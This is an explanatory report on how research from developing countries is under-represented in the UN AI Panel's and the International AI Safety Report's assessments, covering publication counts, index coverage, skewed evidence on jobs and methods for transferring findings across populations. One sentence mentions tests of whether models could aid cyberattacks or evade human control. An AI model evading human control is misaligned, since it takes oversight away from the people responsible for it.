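# Including research from developing countries in international AI assessments

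## What are the international AI assessments, and what evidence do they use?

An international AI assessment is a report in which appointed experts summarise and judge existing research on artificial intelligence for governments, usually without doing new research. Two series of such reports now exist. One comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), 40 experts whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the other, the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which began after governments met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 to discuss the risks of advanced AI.

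Experts who are allowed only to summarise existing research can cover only the places that researchers have already studied. Most AI research comes from rich countries, and most of it is in English. Most of the world's people live in developing countries, defined here as those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income. These countries supply a much smaller share of the evidence base, meaning the studies, data and documents behind an assessment's conclusions. A report can therefore describe the effects of AI on "workers" or "patients" in general when nearly all of those in its sources live in a few countries.

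On jobs, for example, the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 compared data from two rich countries, the United States and Denmark. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed effects near zero. For Latin America, the report cited estimates by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank of whose jobs contain tasks that AI could do. These estimates do not measure what has happened to those jobs. The Panel acknowledged the imbalance and warned that policy built on such evidence may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

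### The UN Panel

The Panel's founding text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is a resolution that the General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025 as number 79/325. The Panel's task is to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Panel members may compare studies, weigh them and point out gaps, but the resolution makes no provision for them to run surveys or commission trials in developing countries or elsewhere, and it gives them no research budget. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide secretariat support within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, including for the travel of participants from developing countries. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder, supported the work on the first report.

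The Panel must submit one summary report to the Assembly each year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. It may also publish thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. It does not cover military uses of AI. Members come from all five UN regions and serve for three years in a personal capacity. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

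The resolution also allows the Panel to form working groups and to consult outside experts informally. These powers are probably the most useful for bringing in research from developing countries, because the Assembly set no rule on who the outside experts should be. The Panel could ask a health ministry in Malawi which evaluations it has on file, or ask economists in Bogotá what they have published in Spanish.

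The Panel has worked quickly so far. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, an open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications, and the 40 members first met on 3 March 2026. The General Assembly received a briefing on the Panel on 19 June, according to an automatically generated transcript (United Nations, 2026). The Preliminary Report followed on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual meeting of governments and other interested groups, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. To write the report, the members met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. Three months left little time for outside consultation, and the UN Panel described the report as a baseline for wider consultation with external experts.

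A thematic brief on what countries need to benefit from AI came out in November 2026. The UN Innovation Network's notice, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, summarises the brief as finding that building the most advanced models is only one route to AI capacity, and that systems that work well in English can perform much worse in many underrepresented languages. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement among UN members that led to the Panel's creation.

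### The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report is older and has a narrower subject. Its first edition appeared on 29 January 2025. *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the announcement by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025), listed France, China and the United States among the more than 30 countries that had mandated it. The British government provides the secretariat, now together with the Canadian institute Mila, and committed to doing so until governments agree on a long-term international home for the report.

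The writers publish shorter updates between editions. Wikipedia's *International AI Safety Report* lists a First Key Update of 15 October 2025, on AI capabilities and their implications for risk. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report released the second edition on 3 February 2026, under the headline *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The United States withheld its support from that edition, according to a TIME article by Harry Booth that Wikipedia lists. The second edition is much larger than the UN Panel's document. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing from a British research institute, puts it at 220 pages with 1,451 references.

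Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second edition that a team of more than 30 people drafts the text. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members come from over 30 countries and international organisations, including Kenya, India and Brazil. The advisers give technical feedback, but the writers decide what to do with it, and neither the advisers nor their governments have a veto.

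The second edition covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and focuses on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first edition, published in 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope partly to complement the UN Panel, which can cover these subjects.

This choice affects how much research from developing countries the Safety Report can use. Companies in a few countries build nearly all the most capable models, and much of the evidence on whether a model could help with a cyberattack or evade human control comes from tests by those companies or by specialists with access to their systems. A more thorough search for studies from Peru or Bangladesh would change those chapters only a little, but it could greatly change others, such as those on labour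 markets, scams and manipulation, where the results depend on who uses AI and for what. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so researchers in many places have had fewer users to study.

| | UN Panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | Governments at the Bletchley summit, November 2023 |
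| Writers | 40 members with three-year terms | The chair and a team of more than 30 |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
| Latest full report | Preliminary Report, 1 July 2026 | Second edition, 3 February 2026 |
| References | 386 | 1,451 |
| Shorter publications | Thematic briefs | Key Updates |
| Main occasion | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | International AI summits |

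The two assessments are less separate than the table suggests. Bengio leads both, and the UN Panel repeatedly cites the 2026 Safety Report, including on safety testing and the weakness of current governance. Where it does, both documents rely on the same studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### The climate and biodiversity models

Both AI assessments follow the pattern of earlier international scientific assessments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, brings together hundreds of volunteer scientists to assess published research on climate change. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012, does similar work on nature and also draws on the knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities. The UN AI Advisory Body, a temporary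 group of advisers, named the IPCC as a precedent when it proposed a scientific panel on AI in *Governing AI for Humanity*. The British government called the first Safety Report "inspired by" the IPCC's work.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so a delegation can object if the draft overlooks its region, although the final wording must still match the underlying science. The AI assessments did not adopt this process. Nobody outside the UN Panel approves its findings, and the Safety Report's writers have full discretion over theirs. This protects both assessments from political pressure, but it also means the writers or reviewers have to notice for themselves if a region is missing.

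### From a study to a sentence

Research from a developing country can drop out of an assessment at six points. Nobody may do the study, or somebody may do it but never publish it. If it is published, the main databases may not index it, the assessors may not find it, or they may find it but not trust it. Lastly, they may use it in a chapter but leave it, or its limits, out of the summary that most governments read.

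A study from Rwanda overcame nearly all the obstacles to inclusion in an international AI assessment. In 2025, P. M. Mastel and three co-authors presented an evaluation of Mbaza RBC, a chatbot for Rwanda's community health workers, at a workshop of a large AI conference. Having a paper at all sets the study apart, because a ministry that tries out a chatbot may write only an internal memo. A team that does write a paper may publish it in a local journal or a workshop that the big databases do not cover.

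It is unclear how the UN Panel found the Rwandan paper. The Panel's account of its process describes meetings but no search strategy, so it presumably relied largely on its members' own knowledge of the field. The study it cites beside the Rwandan paper also suggests this. That study, a May 2026 preprint on AI support for clinicians in Kenya, has a Panel member, Bilal Mateen, as its first author. His membership may well explain how a paper only weeks old was cited in a report published on 1 July. A team without such a connection would have found it harder to get such a recent paper cited.

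The Panel also did not publish criteria for which sources to trust. In the same passage, it reports that an AI health assistant reached 93% accuracy in sorting patients, compared with 85% for a foreign product, citing a trade-press article about tests of a system from the Russian company Sber. If that is acceptable evidence, a careful evaluation by an African health ministry should be too, but a researcher in such a ministry cannot know whether the Panel would accept it.

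The wording changed most at the last step, from the Panel's chapter on health to its executive summary. In the chapter, the Panel wrote that Rwandan health workers "responded positively" to a tool that translates into and from Kinyarwanda, the national language, and that the Kenyan research showed improved outcomes from similar support in English. In the executive summary, the Panel claimed more broadly that in low-resource settings, nurses and other health workers who see patients first are providing "better-quality healthcare services" with the help of AI tools that developers have fitted to local languages. The summary has no reference numbers, but this claim is most likely based on those two studies. If so, the Panel generalised from one or two countries to "low-resource settings" and reported a favourable opinion of a tool as better care. The improved outcomes came from Kenya, where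 the tool worked in English, so neither study, as the Panel describes them, shows that a tool in a local language improved treatment.

The UN Panel warns in two chapters that research on AI's impacts concentrates on rich, English-language settings, but it leaves this warning out of the executive summary and the report's list of seven example evidence gaps. Its website offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. An official who reads only Arabic or Spanish therefore gets the summary's claim about low-resource settings without the warning.

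A much-quoted figure about developing countries has also lost precision as it was repeated. In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, were party to none. The count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The Preliminary Report, which got the figure through the UN's trade and development body UNCTAD, describes the 118 countries as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". That claim is stronger than the original count supports, because every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly, which adopted two of the excluded texts. The figure also measures government participation rather than research, so a country outside all seven initiatives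 can still have universities that study AI.

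## How much AI research comes from developing countries?

Researchers in China and India wrote about a quarter of the English-language AI papers that appeared in 2024, while those in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America together wrote about 2%. A single total for "developing countries" would mostly count papers from China and India, so those two need separate figures.

The answer also depends on what one counts. Studies can be counted by where their authors work, where the people or AI systems they studied are, what language they are written in, or whether a bibliographic index (a searchable database of publications) lists them. These measures often give different results. If a team at an American university studies call-centre workers in Manila, the study is American by author and Philippine by setting. If a Brazilian team studies teachers in São Paulo and publishes in Portuguese in a university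 journal, the study is Brazilian on both measures, but a count of English papers misses it, and a count from a selective index may too.

### Where the authors work

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, includes a widely used count. The team used software to identify about 258,000 AI publications from 2024 among the computer science publications in OpenAlex, a free index. Each paper counts once for every country where at least one author has an affiliation, whatever that author contributed. A study led by a Kenyan team therefore adds no more to Kenya's total than a study for which a Kenyan co-author supplied some of the data.

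| Authors' location | Share of all AI papers, 2024 | Share of papers with a known location |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 29% |
| India | 7.6% | 12% |
| United States | 7.3% | 12% |
| Europe | 11.1% | 18% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Unknown | 37–39% | – |

The right-hand column recalculates the shares without the papers that have no known location. These papers outnumber sub-Saharan Africa's by about 45 to 1, and their geographic mix probably differs from that of the rest. In a study of African journals, *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex*, Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck (2024) found that OpenAlex's records were much more complete for papers that also appear in Scopus or Web of Science, the two main commercial indexes. These indexes list fewer journals from poorer countries,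 so the papers with missing locations may come disproportionately from those countries. The true shares for Africa and Latin America could therefore be somewhat higher than the table suggests, although they would still be small. By comparison, roughly one in seven of the world's people live in sub-Saharan Africa.

Missing locations also help explain why published figures for China differ so much. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share at nearly 36% by 2025, about twice the AI Index figure for 2024. Excluding papers with unknown locations closes more than half of that gap. The rest presumably comes from the different years and different definitions of an AI paper.

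South Asia had 8.3% of the papers, but its countries other than India together had less than 1%. India has a smaller share of the most-cited papers than of all papers. By Stanford HAI's count, authors in India contributed to four of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, compared with 41 for China and 46 for the United States. No other developing country is among the ten places with the most such papers.

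Participation in AI research is growing, but roles are not becoming more equal. The conference paper *Connected, but on whose terms?* (Steinert, Reyes-González and Tavares, 2026) traces co-authorship of AI papers across 185 countries from 2015 to 2024. India rose sharply, and Singapore became a gateway for South-eastern Asia. Regional activity often concentrated in new centres like these, and many other countries still had few partners to choose from.

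Research on how AI affects people is far more geographically concentrated than AI research as a whole. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) sorted 692 papers on bias in AI systems by their authors' countries. The first author, who usually leads the work, was in the United States for 48.7% of the papers, in China for 7% (51 papers) and in India for 3% (20 papers). In the largest group of papers, on general methods for defining and reducing bias, the American share was 58.3% and China's was 1.3%. Researchers in other areas borrow those methods, so a definition of fairness that suits American courts or hospitals can end up in a study of patients elsewhere. The paper also cites an earlier count of research on fairness in health AI, in which 82.2% of authors came from high-income countries.

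Most papers in the AI Index are technical, with machine learning and computer vision the largest topics, and China's and India's high totals reflect that. Assessments of bias, jobs or schooling draw on a smaller literature, to which those totals are much less relevant.

For the bias count, Shrestha and colleagues, most of whom work at a research centre in Nepal, searched Scopus and several engineering databases. The count excludes studies in local journals that those databases omit, so it may overstate the imbalance in what researchers write.

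Another measure is how much scientists in other fields use AI in their work. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) counts such papers by the first author's country. Rich countries produce the most per person. In the physical sciences and engineering, high rates have spread to nearly every region except sub-Saharan Africa. India and its neighbours do not produce especially many of these papers per person, but a large share of their research uses AI.

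### What language the studies are in

The AI Index counts only papers in English, so it cannot show how much research appears in other languages. Its figure for China leaves out papers in Chinese, and its 1.2% figure for Latin America leaves out those in Spanish and Portuguese. Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian universities work largely in English, so the Index probably omits little of their research. It may omit much more from Brazil, Senegal and Indonesia.

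The missing papers are hard to count because OpenAlex, which lists publications in many languages, sometimes labels the language wrongly. *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals* (Maddi, Maisonobe and Boukacem-Zeghmouri, 2024) describes a test in which another team checked 6,836 articles by hand. OpenAlex covered languages other than English more evenly than Web of Science did, but it labelled too many articles as English. A count that relied on those labels would overstate the share of research published in English.

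### Which journals the indexes list

The owners of Scopus and Web of Science choose journals that meet certain standards, while OpenAlex gathers whatever it can find. Maddi and colleagues compared how well the three databases cover ROAD, a directory of 62,701 free-to-read journals and similar publications around the world. OpenAlex listed 55% of them, Scopus 12% and Web of Science 10%.

They then calculated a coverage index by dividing each region's share of the journals in a database by its share of the journals in ROAD. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal. Oceania scored 4.30 in Web of Science, 3.39 in Scopus and 1.46 in OpenAlex. A region with 2% of the world's free-to-read journals and a score of 4.30 would appear, from the database, to have 8.6% of them.

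The developing regions do not all fare alike:

- **Africa** falls below 1 in all three databases, and OpenAlex under-represents it about as much as Web of Science does.
- **Latin America** depends on the choice of database. South American journals are over-represented in Scopus and OpenAlex but under-represented in Web of Science.
- **Asia** falls below 1 in all three, though OpenAlex comes closer to proportion. Indonesia complicates this result. Since 2019 its government has required universities to set up open-access journals, and it now has more titles in ROAD than any other country. The many new Indonesian titles raise Asia's share of the directory, which makes the databases' coverage of Asia look worse.

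For Africa, Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck counted the journals and papers themselves. They included African Journals Online, a website that hosts journals from 39 African countries.

| | OpenAlex | Scopus | Web of Science | African Journals Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African journals, by each source's own country labels | 3,115 | 391 | 276 | 739 |
| African journals, by a merged list | 3,511 | 589 | 434 | 739 |
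| Papers in the merged list's journals, 1996–2022 | 1,055,096 | 392,625 | 357,879 | 205,029 |

The second row is higher because the sources disagree about which journals are African. Scopus and Web of Science classify journals by the publisher's country, so a journal with an African editorial board and a British publisher can count as British. Scopus labelled about a third of the merged-list journals it carries as being from another country.

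OpenAlex has 2.7 times as many papers from African journals as Scopus, but Africa's share of the index hardly changes because OpenAlex also has many more journals from everywhere else. Dividing the merged-list figures by Maddi and colleagues' journal totals for each database puts African journals at about 2% of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science. This is approximate because the two teams used slightly different versions of the databases. Using each source's own country labels, the share is 1.8% in OpenAlex, 1.3% in Scopus and 1.2% in Web of Science. OpenAlex is therefore much more useful to an assessment team looking for African studies, but how the index assigns countries matters more if the team wants to measure Africa's share.

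The choice of index also affects which subjects are covered. According to *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024), the two commercial indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, over-represent natural science, engineering and biomedicine and under-represent the social sciences and humanities. A Colombian study of how shopkeepers use AI is therefore less likely to appear in them, because of both its subject and its place of publication.

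### Where the studies take place: the UN Panel's evidence on jobs

Indexes record where authors work but not where their research took place, so identifying the setting requires checking each study. The UN Panel warns in section 2.3 of the Preliminary Report that the evidence on AI's impacts is "concentrated in high-income, English-language contexts" and that economic studies lean towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. The chapter on the economy adds that the evidence concentrates on easily measured digital tasks.

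These biases can all exclude the same person. For example, a market trader in Lagos who uses a chatbot to write to suppliers lives in a developing country and has no employer or contract, and no company records how long her messages take. A study based on the payroll data of large Nigerian companies would correct the geographic bias but still exclude her.

The Panel cites no source for its statement in section 2.3 and gives no figures. Section 4.1 lists seven example evidence gaps: productivity, labour markets, chemical and biological misuse, the environment, the AI supply chain, governance instruments, and effects on individuals and societies. Geography has no separate entry. Under labour markets, the Panel writes that current research allows no clear conclusion, but it does not mention where that research was done. A funder who used the list to set priorities would see a reason to pay for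 more studies of jobs, but no reason to favour studies in developing countries.

A small count of references can make the Panel's statement more concrete. In sections 2.3 and 2.5, the Panel supports its claims about jobs and productivity with references 54 to 58 and 87 to 89. These eight entries cover seven works, because references 56 and 87 are the same paper. The table below credits each work to every country where its authors' institutions are, and lists international organisations separately. A work's setting is the place where the workers were, if the Panel gives it. A company's head office does not count as the setting, because large companies employ people in many countries.

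| Reference | Subject | Authors' institutions | Setting named by the Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | Employment of young workers | United States | United States |
| 55 | Employment, hours and wages | United States, Denmark | Denmark |
| 56 and 87 | Writing tasks | United States | None |
| 57 | Customer support | United States | None |
| 58 | Fiscal policy | International Monetary Fund | None |
| 88 | Software development | United States | None |
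| 89 | Consulting | Mainly United States | None |

Six of the seven works have authors at American institutions, and the seventh comes from an organisation based in Washington. None has an author at a university in a developing country, and all seven are in English. The only study settings the Panel names are the United States and Denmark, so a reader could easily conclude that none of the evidence came from a developing country.

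*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which is reference 57, studies customer-support agents who used an AI assistant that suggested replies while they chatted with customers. Agents with access to the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond work at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but an online summary, *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), reports that 89% of the 5,172 agents were outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines.

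The Panel cites this study as evidence that AI may narrow gaps in skill, but does not mention the Philippines. Readers of the Preliminary Report therefore cannot tell that one of the better-known findings about AI and work comes largely from a lower-middle-income country. The study does not remove the other biases, because customer support by online chat is formal, digital and easy to measure, which is the kind of work the Panel says researchers already favour.

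The other four works without a named setting might also include workers in developing countries, particularly the works on software developers and consultants, whose employers may operate internationally. An assessment team could find this out by recording each study's setting as it reads, which would take a few minutes per paper. The seven works come from two short passages and make up less than 2% of the Panel's reference list. They leave out the estimates for Latin America that the Panel cites in its chapter on the economy, so the count illustrates the method better than it describes the whole report.

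Comparable evidence from developing countries does exist. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment with customer-service agents on the Chinese e-commerce platform Alibaba. Agents with an AI assistant worked faster and received higher ratings, and those who started with the lowest ratings improved their ratings most. The paper appeared in March 2026, four months before the Preliminary Report, and is not among the seven works. Citing it beside the study of mainly Philippine agents would have shown that weaker performers gained most in both studies.

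Even research about developing countries can be geographically narrow. According to the technology blog ICTworks, a study by Toupin and Siad found that publications on AI for development concentrate on Africa. An assessment that relied on this literature would contain little about Indonesia, Pakistan or Bangladesh.

### Why researchers in developing countries publish less

Lack of money is an obvious cause, especially for research with high computing costs. The UN Panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. Few universities in developing countries can train a large model or run thousands of tests on one. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, a policy organisation in Geneva, adds that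 most developing countries have limited digital skills and infrastructure. But computing power cannot be the whole explanation. Surveys of how nurses use chatbots are also scarce, though they need only interviewers and a modest grant.

Many open-access journals charge authors, and a fee that a European research grant easily covers can exceed a lecturer's monthly salary in a poorer country. "Diamond" journals charge neither authors nor readers, but the commercial indexes cover them less well than OpenAlex does, so the work of a researcher who avoids the fee may be harder to find. Journals that run on Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program, have the same problem. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck cite a count in which OpenAlex listed 63.8% of these journals, Scopus 7.2% and Web of Science 1.2%.

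Researchers also need to read other people's work, but subscriptions are expensive, and researchers without one often have to ask the authors for a copy. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) reports that the requester's apparent race and institution affect access to articles and data.

Conferences matter more in AI than in most sciences. They account for nearly a quarter of the papers in the AI Index, and many researchers regard the best conferences as equal to leading journals. Presenting a paper often requires paying for a flight and getting a visa, usually at short notice, and a researcher whose visa application fails misses the chance to meet future co-authors and reviewers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America remain under-represented at the leading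 conferences. China is an exception.

Many researchers leave developing countries. The same paper cites an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers move abroad. Emigration also affects the statistics, because counts by institution classify a Nigerian researcher who moves to Toronto as Canadian, even if she still studies Nigeria. The direction of these moves may be changing. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, most steeply in the last year. It is too early to say whether more of them will stay in developing countries or go to other rich countries.

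Writing in English is also a barrier, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 offered a partial test of how much it matters. If language were the main obstacle, a cheap tool that improves English prose should have helped researchers in poorer countries publish more. *Conversion Without Redistribution* (2026), a preprint on academic publishing in general, compared two subjects where prose matters a lot (communication and marketing) with two where it matters less (geometry and condensed matter physics). Its group of poorer countries covered low- and lower-middle-income countries, including India but not China.

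The share of papers with an author from the poorer group rose from 9.1% to 10.6% in the two prose-heavy subjects and from 11.3% to 11.6% in the other two. The relative gain was larger for first authors, at 3.7 percentage points in 2023 and 2.9 in 2024. But across a wider set of ten subjects, these countries' research output showed no stable shift. The comparison cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other changes after 2022. Still, it suggests that help with English lets some researchers lead more papers but does not make up for a lack of data, funding and contacts.

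Reviewers' ideas about which topics are important may be the hardest cause to measure. An editor in London may consider a study of AI and farm work in Malawi to be of local interest, but see a study of American office workers as a contribution to economics. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck describe how this view affected African publishing. National journals grew from the 1960s, but universities later gave more credit for articles in "international" journals, whose publishers were mostly in rich countries. This gave researchers who wanted promotion a reason to choose subjects that interested foreign editors.

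Findings from a small country need not be treated as "local". Denmark has about six million people, fewer than Malawi, yet the UN Panel twice uses Danish data as evidence of how AI affects employment. This is reasonable, because Denmark keeps unusually complete records of its workers. But it means a study's influence depends partly on the quality of a country's administrative data, which Malawian researchers cannot improve by writing better papers.

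## Can findings from rich countries be applied elsewhere?

Some findings from rich countries can be applied elsewhere. A finding carries over to a new place when whatever produced it is also present there, and some kinds of AI finding meet this condition much more often than others. Most studies come from a few rich countries. A difference between where the evidence comes from and where an assessment applies its conclusion is called regional skew, and it leads to errors when AI's effects differ between places.

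### How skew becomes error

Suppose that 44 studies measure how much an AI assistant raises workers' output. (The example is invented.) Forty of them took place in rich countries and found a gain of 15%. Four took place elsewhere and found a gain of 3%. A reviewer who gives every study the same weight gets:

(40 × 15% + 4 × 3%) ÷ 44 = 13.9%

This is the average across studies, but a reader who wants to know about the world's workers needs the average across workers. If 18% of workers live in rich countries and 82% live elsewhere, that average is:

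0.18 × 15% + 0.82 × 3% = 5.2%

The average across studies is more than two and a half times the average across workers, even though all 44 studies measured their own workers correctly. Further research in the same places would make the problem slightly worse. With 80 rich-country studies instead of 40, the average across studies would rise to 14.4% and look more reliable because it drew on more studies. The average across workers would stay at 5.2%.

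Weighting the average by where workers live matters more than the exact shares used. If two thirds of workers lived outside rich countries, the average across workers would be 7%, still about half the average across studies.

A drawback of weighting by workers is that it puts 82% of the weight on four studies. If those four were wrong and the true gain outside rich countries was 8%, the worldwide figure would rise from 5.2% to 9.3%. An assessment team would do better to report the two regional figures separately and say how few studies support the lower one. Separate figures are also more useful to a labour minister in Dhaka, because the 5.2% average doesn't describe workers in Bangladesh.

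### Adjusting a result for another population

Weighting by region requires at least a few studies from each region. Where there are none, assessors may still know why an effect varies, and they can sometimes use that knowledge to adjust a foreign result. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is legitimate. They call the problem "transportability": whether researchers can transfer a causal effect from an experiment in one population to another population that they can only observe. Their simplest formula is:

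`P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)`

The symbols have these meanings:

- `x` is the treatment, such as working with an AI assistant. Writing `do(x)` means that an experimenter assigned the treatment, so the result does not depend on who would have chosen it.
- `y` is the outcome, such as output per hour.
- `z` is a factor that changes the effect, such as whether a worker has reliable internet access.
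- `P` refers to the population in the experiment, and `P*` to the population that the assessors want to know about.
- `P(y|do(x), z)` is the probability of each outcome under the treatment, among people in the experiment who share a value of `z`.
- `P*(z)` is the share of the new population with that value of `z`.
- `Σz` means adding up the results for all values of `z`.
- `P*(y|do(x))` is the answer, the probability of each outcome if the new population received the treatment.

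Researchers can combine the effect on each group in the experiment with the size of that group in the new population. They then need only a survey in the new country, which is much cheaper than a trial.

The same weights work for average gains. Suppose a trial in a rich country finds that an AI assistant raises output by 17% for workers with reliable internet access and lowers it by 3% for the others, who lose time when the connection drops. If 90% of workers in the trial had reliable access, the average gain was 0.9 × 17% − 0.1 × 3% = 15%. In a country where only 30% have it, the predicted average gain is 0.3 × 17% − 0.7 × 3% = 3%. Internet access alone could explain all of the difference between the 15% and the 3% in the earlier example.

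The prediction is right only if workers with the same internet access respond to the assistant in the same way in both countries. It will be wrong if, for example, the assistant works poorly in the second country's language. The formula also needs data that are often missing. It cannot be used if the trial did not record who had reliable access, or if the second country has no survey of it. And if every worker in the trial had reliable access, as is likely in a large office, the trial contains no information about the 70% of the second country's workers who lack it, and no choice of weights can supply that information.

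Pearl and Bareinboim describe two less obvious failures. In one example, researchers want to apply a trial from Los Angeles to New York. The effect varies with age, but they only have data on language skills. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn languages earlier, the original result needs no adjustment, and re-weighting it by language skill would introduce an error. AI assessors could make the same mistake if they used smartphone ownership as a proxy for education. The formula also fails when the treatment changes the factor used for re-weighting. For example, if a company buys a better internet connection so that its staff can use the assistant, the right weights are the shares of workers with good access after the assistant arrives.

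Despite these limits, the formula is useful because assessors must state their assumptions to apply it. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The UN Panel declares such a threat when it warns that rich-country evidence may not suit other places. Stating the assumption behind each finding would help readers more, for example that a productivity gain should hold wherever most workers have reliable internet access and use the tool in English.

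### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

The UN Panel took the contrast between its American and Danish jobs data as evidence that the same technology can have different outcomes under different institutions. That may be true, but the studies differ in more than location.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records on 3.5 to 5 million American workers from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and experienced workers showed no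 comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say this result is descriptive and does not estimate AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Few companies in the sample have fewer than ten employees, so even within the United States the figure mainly reflects larger employers.

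*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces. It covers 11 occupations chosen because chatbots were likely to matter in them, including software development, office work and teaching, and links the answers to official records of earnings and hours. It compares people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release, and does the same for workplaces. Average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out any larger than 2%.

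The American team compared occupations, whereas the Danish team compared users with non-users. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared occupations instead, they found that early-career employment had also declined in exposed Danish occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline. Much of the contrast between the two countries may therefore come from the methods. The Danish records also end in December 2024, 18 months before the American ones. The countries' institutions differ less than one might expect. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, hiring and firing cost employers little in both countries, and workers had taken up AI at similar rates.

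Assessors could easily mistake a difference between two studies' methods for a difference between a rich country and a poor one. If an American study of occupations found job losses and a Kenyan survey of chatbot users found none, an assessor might conclude that Kenyan jobs were safe, even though a Kenyan study of occupations would have found losses too. Before attributing different findings to the countries, assessors need to check that both studies measured the same thing over the same period.

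Neither study has much to say about countries where most people work for themselves or without a contract.

### Trials in Kenya and Nigeria

Randomised trials are easier to interpret because the researchers choose at random who gets the AI tool. Two trials in Africa both used OpenAI's GPT-4 but had very different results.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports on a five-month study of 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, some of whom received an AI business adviser. The researchers detected no average effect on revenues or profits. The journal version reports that owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups seemed to ask similar questions and receive similar advice, but they differed in which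 advice they chose to follow.

In customer support, by contrast, weaker performers gained most, both among the mainly Philippine agents in the American-led study and among those at Alibaba in China. All of these results come largely or wholly from developing countries, so national income cannot explain why they differ. The type of work is a more likely reason. A support agent sees a suggested reply to a specific question and soon learns from the customer whether it helped. A shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales gets a list of ideas and has to judge which suit the shop. An assessor who sorted studies only into "rich" and "developing" would miss this distinction, and might tell governments that AI helps the weakest workers most.

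The transport formula would be difficult to apply to the Kenyan result. To predict the effect in Ghana, an assessor would need to know what share of Ghanaian businesses are "low performing". But the term presumably means low performing relative to the other businesses in the trial, so no Ghanaian survey could measure that share.

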